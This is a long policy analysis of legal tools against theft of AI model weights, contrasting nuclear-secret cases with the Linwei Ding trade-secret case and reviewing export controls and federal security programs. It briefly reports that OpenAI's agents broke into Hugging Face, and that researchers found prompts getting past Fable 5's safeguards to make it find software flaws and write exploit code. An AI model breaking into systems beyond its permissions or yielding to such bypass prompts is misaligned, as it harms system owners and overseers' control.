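Suppose two engineers each copy a protected file to a personal cloud account and show it to nobody. One works at Livermore and copies a weapons code, but must first take the file out on a disk because the classified network has no outside connection. The other works at an AI company and uploads a description of an unreleased training method from a work laptop.

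The Livermore case is fairly simple to prove. Under section 793, prosecutors must show that the code relates to the national defense and that the engineer willfully kept it in a personal account without authority. They don't have to prove that the engineer had a foreign connection, that the code had economic value or that the laboratory had good security. The maximum sentence is 10 years. A separate law against moving classified documents to an unauthorized place carries up to five years. To seek a life sentence for removing Restricted Data, prosecutors would need evidence that the engineer meant to injure the United States or help another country, and the upload alone would not show that.

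Keeping the file would not be enough to convict the engineer at the AI company. Someone from the company would have to explain to a jury how the method gives the company an advantage over competitors and how the company protected the file. If hundreds of employees could open the file without needing it, the defense would argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect it. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the engineer meant to benefit someone other than the company and intended or knew that the company would be harmed. An engineer who claimed to have kept the file as a sample of past work might be acquitted if there was no evidence of a new employer or a business plan.

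Ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage raises the maximum to 15 years and $5 million, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities or agents.

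If both engineers had sent their files to a Chinese intelligence officer, the AI engineer's maximum sentence for economic espionage would still be 15 years. The Livermore engineer could get life in prison under section 794, which also allows the death penalty when the information directly concerns nuclear weapons.

### Wen Ho Lee

The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, resembles the Livermore example. The laboratory divided its computing into four color-coded sections, from green (open) to red (secure), according to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000). Lee's Q clearance let him work in all four. He moved files on the design, construction and testing of nuclear weapons from the secure section to his unsecured office computer, and then onto 10 portable tapes. The Washington Post reported that seven of the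 tapes were missing when prosecutors charged him.

The FBI first suspected Lee of giving China information on the W-88 warhead, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. DOE had him dismissed in March 1999, and in December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts. BBC News' *Scientist faces nuclear charges* (1999) listed 39 counts of tampering with or acquiring Restricted Data and 20 of gathering or keeping defense information. The Restricted Data counts carried life sentences and required proof that Lee meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Yet the indictment did not allege that he had given anything to a foreign government. When the defense demanded to know which nation he had meant to help, prosecutors named several possibilities, including Taiwan, Australia and Switzerland, and suggested he might have wanted to improve his job prospects abroad.

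The classification of the files was also in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as not classified at the time. Many of the files had a label meaning "protect as Restricted Data", which Los Alamos used for computer output that nobody had reviewed. Warhead data are secret under the Atomic Energy Act even before review, so the label did not settle the files' legal status. But the label gave the defense a reasonable argument about what Lee had believed when he copied them.

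Lee spent nine months in jail without bail, mostly in solitary confinement, because the government argued that he might tell someone where the missing tapes were. In August 2000 an FBI agent admitted that at the earlier bail hearing he had given inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct. On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping defense information and agreed to tell investigators what had happened to the tapes. Judge James Parker sentenced him to 278 days, one day less than he had already served.

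Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment (The New York Times, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case*, 2000). But he also apologized for the unfair way the executive branch had held Lee in custody, and said that its top decision-makers had "embarrassed our entire nation" (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*).

Attorney General Janet Reno said the next day that she felt "very comfortable" with the government's decisions, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing* (2000). Later that month, she and FBI Director Louis Freeh defended the prosecution before two Senate committees. Their *Statement for the Record* (2000) set out the steps Lee had to take to move the files and make the tapes. Those steps make an accident implausible, but they do not show that he wanted to help a foreign country.

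### Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

Prosecutors had much better evidence of intent against Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, because the FBI recorded him offering to help another country build a bomb. Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988. He then spent years pressing Congress for a hearing on his scientific ideas and hinted that he might otherwise work for a foreign power. In late 2007 he went to the Venezuelan embassy, according to the *United States' Sentencing Memorandum as to Defendant Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni* (2015).

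In March 2008 Mascheroni met an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official and said that he could help Venezuela develop a nuclear bomb within 10 years. The agent later sent him 12 questions, supposedly from Venezuelan military and scientific staff. In November Mascheroni left a disk at an agreed post office box. It held a coded 132-page document, "A Deterrence Program for Venezuela", and he set his fee for it at $793,000. The agent paid him $20,000 in cash the following June, and in July he delivered another 39 pages. The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010) adds that he planned to claim that the information came from the internet if the relationship failed.

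Prosecutors said the documents contained classified data on explosive yields, quantities of nuclear material and the high explosives needed. The documents did not include a blueprint for a weapon. A classification expert for the defense thought that some of the data would help a country seeking a bomb and that some was of little importance. Venezuela itself had not asked for anything, and prosecutors did not accuse any Venezuelan official of wrongdoing.

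Mascheroni faced life imprisonment under the indictment, but in June 2013 he pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe it would give Venezuela an advantage. He also admitted keeping defense information at home, selling government information and lying to the FBI. The plea agreement limited his sentence to between 24 and 66 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*. Prosecutors asked for 66 months. In January 2015 a judge sentenced him to 60 months, while his wife, who had edited the documents, received a year and a day (Department of Justice, *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison*, 2015).

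Mascheroni had left the laboratory two decades before he sold the data. A former AI engineer's 20-year-old knowledge would probably be worthless or public, so it would no longer be a trade secret, but the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Prosecutors can run stings in trade-secret cases too, because the Economic Espionage Act covers attempts. However, the FBI needs a reason to investigate, and Mascheroni had given it one by threatening Congress and visiting an embassy.

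### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files included details of Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection.

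While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

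In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft after three hours of deliberation (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The maximum sentences totaled 175 years. His lawyer had argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

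The espionage convictions did not last. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the offense does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, according to Courthouse News. After the trial, however, he doubted that Ding had intended to benefit a Chinese instrumentality during the spring 2023 uploads, and called that conclusion a "real stretch" (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). In June he upheld the theft convictions but postponed his decision on whether Ding intended to benefit a foreign entity.

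On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding planned to give it the secrets. At most, Chhabria found, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Part of this reasoning is debatable. A government that buys computing power usually benefits from it, and Ding had told the Shanghai program that he would help China acquire internationally competitive computing. But an ordinary entrepreneur applying for public support might write something similar, and most of that evidence dates from after the uploads. An employee can copy files before looking for a buyer, and until a buyer appears, prosecutors may have no good evidence of whom the theft will benefit.

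On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Business Today reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. As of October 19 he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal such an acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

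Other trade-secret thieves have received longer terms. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at the center of Waymo's dispute with Uber, got 18 months (Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), though President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology that detects missile launches (Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). A former Navy sailor who sold defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000 got 200 months (Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*). The sailor dealt directly with a foreign service, so the different laws explain only part of the gap.

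Congress could make it a crime to copy certain model weights without authorization, regardless of purpose. This would give prosecutors an AI law similar to section 793 of the Espionage Act. It would also cover careless engineers and people who copied files to report a danger, so it would need exceptions that the Espionage Act largely lacks.

### Secret evidence in court

A public trial can reveal the information the defendant allegedly stole. Defendants in classified cases can threaten to disclose secrets in their defense unless the government drops the charges, a tactic lawyers call graymail. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA), which makes the parties settle most disputes over secrets before trial.

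Under section 4 of CIPA, prosecutors can ask the judge in private for permission to withhold classified material from the defense or to provide a summary instead. The defense may object that it cannot answer arguments it has not seen. According to a 2025 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a defendant named Lemma argued that his lawyers were better placed than the judge to recognize useful evidence.

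The defense must also give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal. The judge then decides in a closed hearing whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, prosecutors can offer a summary or admit certain facts instead, and the judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to present a defense. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure, but the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges in response.

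Lee's prosecution ended partway through this process. In August 2000 Parker ruled that Lee's lawyers could use the data he had downloaded as evidence (Orr, 2000, *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case*). If Parker had then rejected the government's substitutes, the government would have had to choose between disclosing weapons data and losing charges. Lee pleaded guilty about six weeks after the ruling. The prospect of that choice probably encouraged the government to settle, although the FBI agent's faulty testimony had also weakened its case.

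CIPA protects only the government's secrets. In a case like Ding's, it could cover an intercepted message that led the FBI to the suspect, but it would not cover Google's chip designs. Trade secrets like those fall under section 1835 of the Economic Espionage Act, which directs judges to issue orders that keep them confidential. A judge can seal documents, close part of a hearing and forbid the defense to share what it learns. The owner can explain under seal why a secret needs protection, and prosecutors can appeal immediately if the judge orders disclosure.

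Even so, the defense lawyers and their experts usually see the secret, and they do not need security clearances to see it. The company's witnesses may also have to describe its security in enough detail to prove that it was reasonable, which could help future thieves. Stolen weights would be easier to protect at trial than a training method, because an expert could show that two files match without displaying their contents. The jury would need some explanation of a training method to decide whether it was secret and valuable.

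Charging only an attempt or a conspiracy can avoid some of this. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), defendants caught in an FBI sting over a cancer drug demanded to see the documents they had tried to buy. An appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the documents contained real trade secrets, because the defendants' guilt depended on what they believed they were buying. This approach works well in a sting but is less useful once an employee has taken the real file.

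### Thieves abroad

American prosecutors can charge a person in China but cannot arrest them there. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial in the United States. Police occasionally arrest a foreign officer who travels abroad. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 after the FBI lured him to Belgium with a promise of aircraft-engine secrets. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

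Foreign companies can be almost as hard to bring to court. Walter Liew, a California engineer, sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment to the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Pangang and its subsidiaries in 2012, but, according to Sidley, judges repeatedly found that the government had not properly delivered the summonses. The problem contributed to a 2016 change in the federal rules. Pangang then claimed the immunity of a foreign state and lost on appeal in 2021 and 2025. The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department permanently dropped the case without giving a reason.

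The government has therefore also started to use sanctions. It imposed the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, according to Foley's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. Officials can impose sanctions without arresting anyone or proving the theft to a jury. But the October measures, described by China Money Network, mainly stop Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. That could hurt a start-up that needs American money but would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

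### Who can bring a case

A company can report a theft, hand over its logs and provide witnesses, as Google did in Ding's case, but it cannot bring federal criminal charges. The Justice Department decides whom to charge, which plea to accept and when to drop a case. DuPont could not have continued the prosecution of Pangang after the government dropped it. California has its own law against trade-secret theft, but local prosecutors make those decisions under it.

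DOE, like a private AI developer, cannot prosecute anyone, since the Atomic Energy Act leaves that to the Attorney General. But DOE is part of the same government, so its officials can argue directly with the Justice Department about which secrets a trial might expose. A developer has less influence, and reporting a theft is risky for it because prosecutors who take the case can subpoena its engineers and documents even if the company would rather keep the matter quiet.

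A company can still sue if prosecutors don't help. The threat of damages may deter an engineer who owns a house in California and wants another job there, but it does little to deter one working for a foreign state. That state can offer the engineer more money than he or she could lose in a lawsuit, and a place to live where American courts cannot enforce a judgment.

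## Bringing a private developer under federal security rules without buying it

Prosecutions and lawsuits come after a theft. To prevent one, the government can bring a frontier developer under some federal security rules while the company stays private. It has four ways to do this under existing law: a classified contract, an export-control order, a voluntary partnership, and compulsion under the Defense Production Act. None of these was designed to protect a company's model weights, and the gaps have led to proposals for new legislation.

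### Classified contracts

Most companies that handle government secrets do so under the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules are in 32 CFR Part 117. A company first needs a facility clearance, a federal finding that it may hold classified information. A federal agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, which cannot apply itself, and show that the company's work requires access to classified information.

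The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most of these cases. The company must be organized under US law and have a record of lawful conduct. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat program all need personal clearances. The company also signs an agreement that lets federal inspectors review its security. Employees who need classified information for the contract can then apply for clearances, and the government pays for the background investigations.

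Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which exists when a foreign interest's power over a company could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. The company must disclose, among other things, any foreign person who owns 5% or more of a class of its shares, any directors who are foreign citizens, and substantial foreign revenue or debt. Frontier developers have foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025.

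A foreign stake does not necessarily disqualify a company, because the remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- If the investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified information is usually enough.
- If it can appoint a director but does not control the company, the company adds cleared American directors who oversee security.
- If it controls the company, it may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. It can sometimes keep a limited voice on the board, but the company may then need a further official finding before it can receive the most sensitive categories, including Restricted Data.

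A facility clearance covers the government's information. Part 117 applies to classified information that an agency gives a contractor or that the contractor produces in classified work. If a developer adapts a model for intelligence analysts, the engineers on that project can get clearances, and the adapted copy can run on a classified network. The company's main copy of the weights stays on commercial servers, outside the program.

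The company also cannot use the program to vet everyone who handles the main copy of its model weights. It may request clearances only for people who need classified information, and the rules forbid it to build up a reserve of cleared staff. The government therefore does not investigate a custodian of the weights who never works on the classified contract. The program still helps the company, since cleared executives can hear classified warnings about foreign intelligence services, and some custodians may be cleared because they also work on the government's project. But if the classified work ends, the government can withdraw the facility clearance, and the employees lose their access.

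An ordinary purchasing rule may do more to protect model weights. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act that Congress passed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers source code, model weights, and the methods, data and software used to develop a model, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists insider threats among the dangers the framework must address. The statute's text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, gives priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most skilled attackers.

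A developer that sells its main model to the Pentagon could therefore be required to secure weights that it still owns. The requirement would apply by contract, once the Pentagon had written the framework into its purchasing rules, and a company could avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. The section also does not make a contractor's guards federal officers or give its recruiters access to intelligence files.

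### The export order of June 12, 2026

Export controls apply to a company whether or not it sells to the government. The Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter, called an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

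On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company one of these letters. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

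Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its comparison with other models is a good reason to doubt that this finding justified a worldwide ban.

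On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter, which noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 18 days offline.

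### The legal basis and deemed exports

Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers listed countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

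The harder legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. The deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, but it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. If a Canadian engineer copies model weights in San Francisco, that is probably a release of technology. If the same engineer types a question into Fable 5, the answer does not reveal the weights, the design or the source code.

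Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the second case is probably not a release. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could respond that a user can learn from a model's answers by distilling it into another model, but distillation, like reconstructing source code, takes a great deal of work that an ordinary user does not do.

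Earlier government positions also weaken the order. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over such access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Such challenges are difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company normally has to argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that they misjudged the danger.

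Controls on model weights would have a much stronger legal basis than controls on ordinary use. The Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that would have added some model weights to the export-control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. If a license requirement covered a model's weights, an engineer who willfully sent them to China without a license could face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the engineer meant to help a foreign government. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on the second of these points.

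Even a well-drafted export control would leave much of a developer's security unchanged. It would restrict foreign staff, but an American citizen working for a foreign intelligence service could keep the same access. It would not give the company intelligence about its employees or require isolated networks or guards. The June order kept foreigners from using the models, but the weights remained on the same servers with the same defenses.

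### Technology control plans

Companies that handle export-controlled technology usually manage foreign employees' access through a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see what. Just Security lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Cleared companies with significant foreign ownership often need a plan too.

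An aircraft factory's plan might keep a foreign engineer out of one workshop and away from certain drawings, and the company can check its records to see who opened the files. At an AI developer, a model can also produce controlled information that nobody stored in a file. An employee testing an unreleased model might ask about a missile component and get an answer that requires a license. Just Security therefore recommends that AI developers log the questions and answers instead of access to files.

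A developer can write such a plan without waiting for an order. It would have been in a better position on June 12 if it had already known which employees were foreign persons and been able to block only their access. The plan would not have solved the same problem for customers, who vastly outnumber employees and whose citizenship the company ordinarily has no reason to know. The department can also make a plan a condition of a license, which turns a company's internal rules into federal obligations.

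### Voluntary partnerships

Just before the export order, President Trump chose a voluntary approach in two documents. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that neither mentioned export controls.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may offer the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

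Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without violating the order. The framework deals mainly with what a model can do to other people's computers. The order requires agencies to protect a developer's model from theft and insiders while they test it, but it sets no security standard for the developer's own buildings, staff or networks.

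The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer could decline to participate and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. A developer that joined would have to rely on the government's security as well as its own.

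The second document, NSPM-11, comes closer to the protection that weapons laboratories have. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, DOE, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include:

- help with vetting personnel;
- intelligence about threats;
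- joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- research that companies cannot carry out alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
- technical support like that given to defense contractors.

Vetting would be the most valuable form of help because a company has no substitute for federal intelligence files. But section 4(c) does not specify whether agencies will search those files, who will decide whether an employee passes, or whether a rejected employee can appeal. A presidential memorandum also cannot override privacy statutes or the employment laws that limit private vetting. Agencies may choose which forms of help to offer, their work depends on available funding, and no company can sue to obtain help.

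Section 4(b) of the memorandum, which covers the government's own computing needs, gave officials 90 days to prepare a roadmap that should include AI facilities with high security requirements. A developer might one day train a model in such a facility, but the memorandum does not guarantee any company space there, and construction would depend on appropriations.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and there is little public evidence of what the agencies have delivered. NSPM-11 did not require a public report on the partnerships, and it assigned sensitive national security issues to a classified annex, so some help may have remained secret. But on November 30, Feldman and colleagues were still urging Washington to take responsibility for developers' security. The poor security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic reported on December 4 also give little sign of rapid improvement. Two months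 is a short time to harden a data center, but long enough to begin vetting the few people who can copy the model weights stored there.

### The Defense Production Act

If a company refused a partnership, officials might turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Title III provides money to expand production, and Title VII lets the government collect information from industry.

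Many of these powers are temporary. The last long renewal, in 2018, ran until September 30, 2025, and they have since depended on shorter extensions. To use Title I against an AI developer, a president would therefore need an extension to be in force when he issued the order.

The Act works best when the government wants something a company already sells. It could put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for computing time, or give a developer priority for secure hardware it needs for defense work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a priority order if it does not supply the product or service, or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that guarding its own weights to a federal standard is not a service it sells.

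The government could reply that it is ordering a secure model, and that it cannot rely on one whose weights a foreign intelligence service has copied or altered. This argument would be fairly persuasive for a copy the developer supplied to the Pentagon, but much less so for unreleased models or for rules on whom the company could hire. Willfully violating a Title I order is a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

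In October 2023, President Biden used the information power to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report the physical and cyber measures that protected their weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could restore the requirement as long as the information power remains in force. Officials would then know how weak a company's defenses were, but they would need some other authority to make the company improve them.

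Two permanent parts of the Act could also help. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Developers could use it to adopt a common security standard without fear that rivals or customers would sue them for collusion. Section 721 is the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for national security risks. The president can block or undo a covered investment in an AI developer even if the company has no classified contract. The committee reviews only foreign investment, so it would not make an entirely American-owned developer protect its weights.

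### Proposals for new authority

Supporters of a new law argue that developers will not buy enough security on their own. Sella Nevo's proposal for a national program to reach SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, gives two reasons. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or sabotage. If a foreign intelligence service hid a flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, for instance, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not.

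RAND's study of security compliance regimes also identifies competitive pressure as a weakness of voluntary commitments. Public research money would help with defenses that no single company wants to pay for, such as shielding for large data centers, but it would not stop a company under competitive pressure from leaving those defenses out to save time. To prevent that, the government would have to impose the same duty on every company.

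Congress could model security rules for AI developers on those for the electricity industry, where federal officials don't have to write every technical rule. An industry organization drafts cybersecurity standards for the power grid, and a federal commission approves them and can make companies comply. The SL5 Task Force could similarly draft an AI standard, but it is still working on a preliminary version, and a regulator would need staff who could judge the standard.

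Chemical plants offer a precedent for vetting. Under a federal program that began in 2007, high-risk plants had to check people with access to dangerous areas for ties to terrorism, and could submit their names for the government to check against its terrorist watchlist. Congress let the program expire in July 2023, and the checks stopped. A similar program for custodians of model weights would need a different database, since foreign intelligence officers and their recruits rarely appear on a terrorist watchlist. It would also need permanent authority, or companies could lose the service because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

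Several measures already in law or before Congress would add parts of such a system:

- Section 6601 of the 2025 defense act requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare reports. Guidance can tell a company what to build, but the company remains free to ignore it.
- The House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would expand the center, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.
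- S. 4656, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, concerns companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June, would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits. ML Strategies notes that it would also override some state laws for three years. Under Rep. Trahan's office's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would need a license.
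- The FRONTIER Act is another vehicle for new duties. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Guidance, audits and disclosure are the main tools for bringing a private developer under federal security rules without buying it, but they only indirectly address the weapons laboratories' advantage in vetting. An auditor can confirm that a company interviewed a custodian's references, but not that the custodian has no secret contact with a foreign intelligence service.

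Some proposals go further. War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI developers to privately owned nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules cannot protect the developers from Chinese espionage. IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for the government to help protect model weights as strategic assets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside the companies and publishing a scale of hazards that DOE's laboratories would help write.

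Resident examiners would improve on the private version of SL5, in which a company's own security chief certifies its rooms. They could watch how staff handled model weights daily instead of reading a report once a year. But the proposed hazard scale rates models by their dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. A model useful mainly for automating AI research might rank low and still be the one a foreign state most wanted. A security law would therefore need a separate test for how attractive a model is to thieves.

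### Government leverage

The main objection to these routes is that a company that depends on officials for contracts, licenses or vetting will find it hard to refuse their other demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why this worry is reasonable. The company would not allow the military to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it or label it a supply-chain risk. He chose the label, which the Pentagon formally applied in March.

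Officials can use this designation to exclude a supplier from sensitive government purchases. Congress was mainly concerned that an adversary would sabotage equipment or software, whereas Anthropic was an American company in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

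The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, because a commander cannot depend on a model that its maker can switch off or change during an operation. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to prevent this through contract terms or other means, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But the government could have met the concern by buying from another company. A supply-chain label does further damage because other contractors may stop using the product too.

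The same leverage could weaken security. A developer labeled a risk would have trouble finding an agency to sponsor a facility clearance, and its staff might lose the clearances they had. The government would then be withdrawing protection from model weights that foreign intelligence services still wanted to steal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also points out that a company with such a label has little power to refuse the supposedly voluntary access in Executive Order 14409. The June export order made refusal look even riskier. That month OpenAI, too, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

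The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration has in effect created a licensing system without a law. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take control of AI security in any case because the risks are real, but fears this will concentrate power in intelligence agencies or political appointees.

The best reply is to replace private bargaining with a statute. Congress could define which companies the law covers, what officials can demand and how a company can appeal. It could also forbid agencies from withholding security help because of a dispute over how the military uses a model. After the June order, Anthropic itself called for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A statute would not remove political pressure, but it would give a company specific rules it could enforce in court.

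### Scrutiny, foreign staff and speed

Federal security rules can also hide decisions from the public. Commerce sent its June letter privately, and the public learned the wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the Center for American Progress reports that the White House has refused to publish its framework. Outside researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

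Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government does not need to hide the procedure, the legal basis or the right of appeal. RUSI contrasts the executive order with the European Union's AI Act, a public law that lets officials demand access to a model. The United States could also set out its powers in a public law and keep only the test questions secret.

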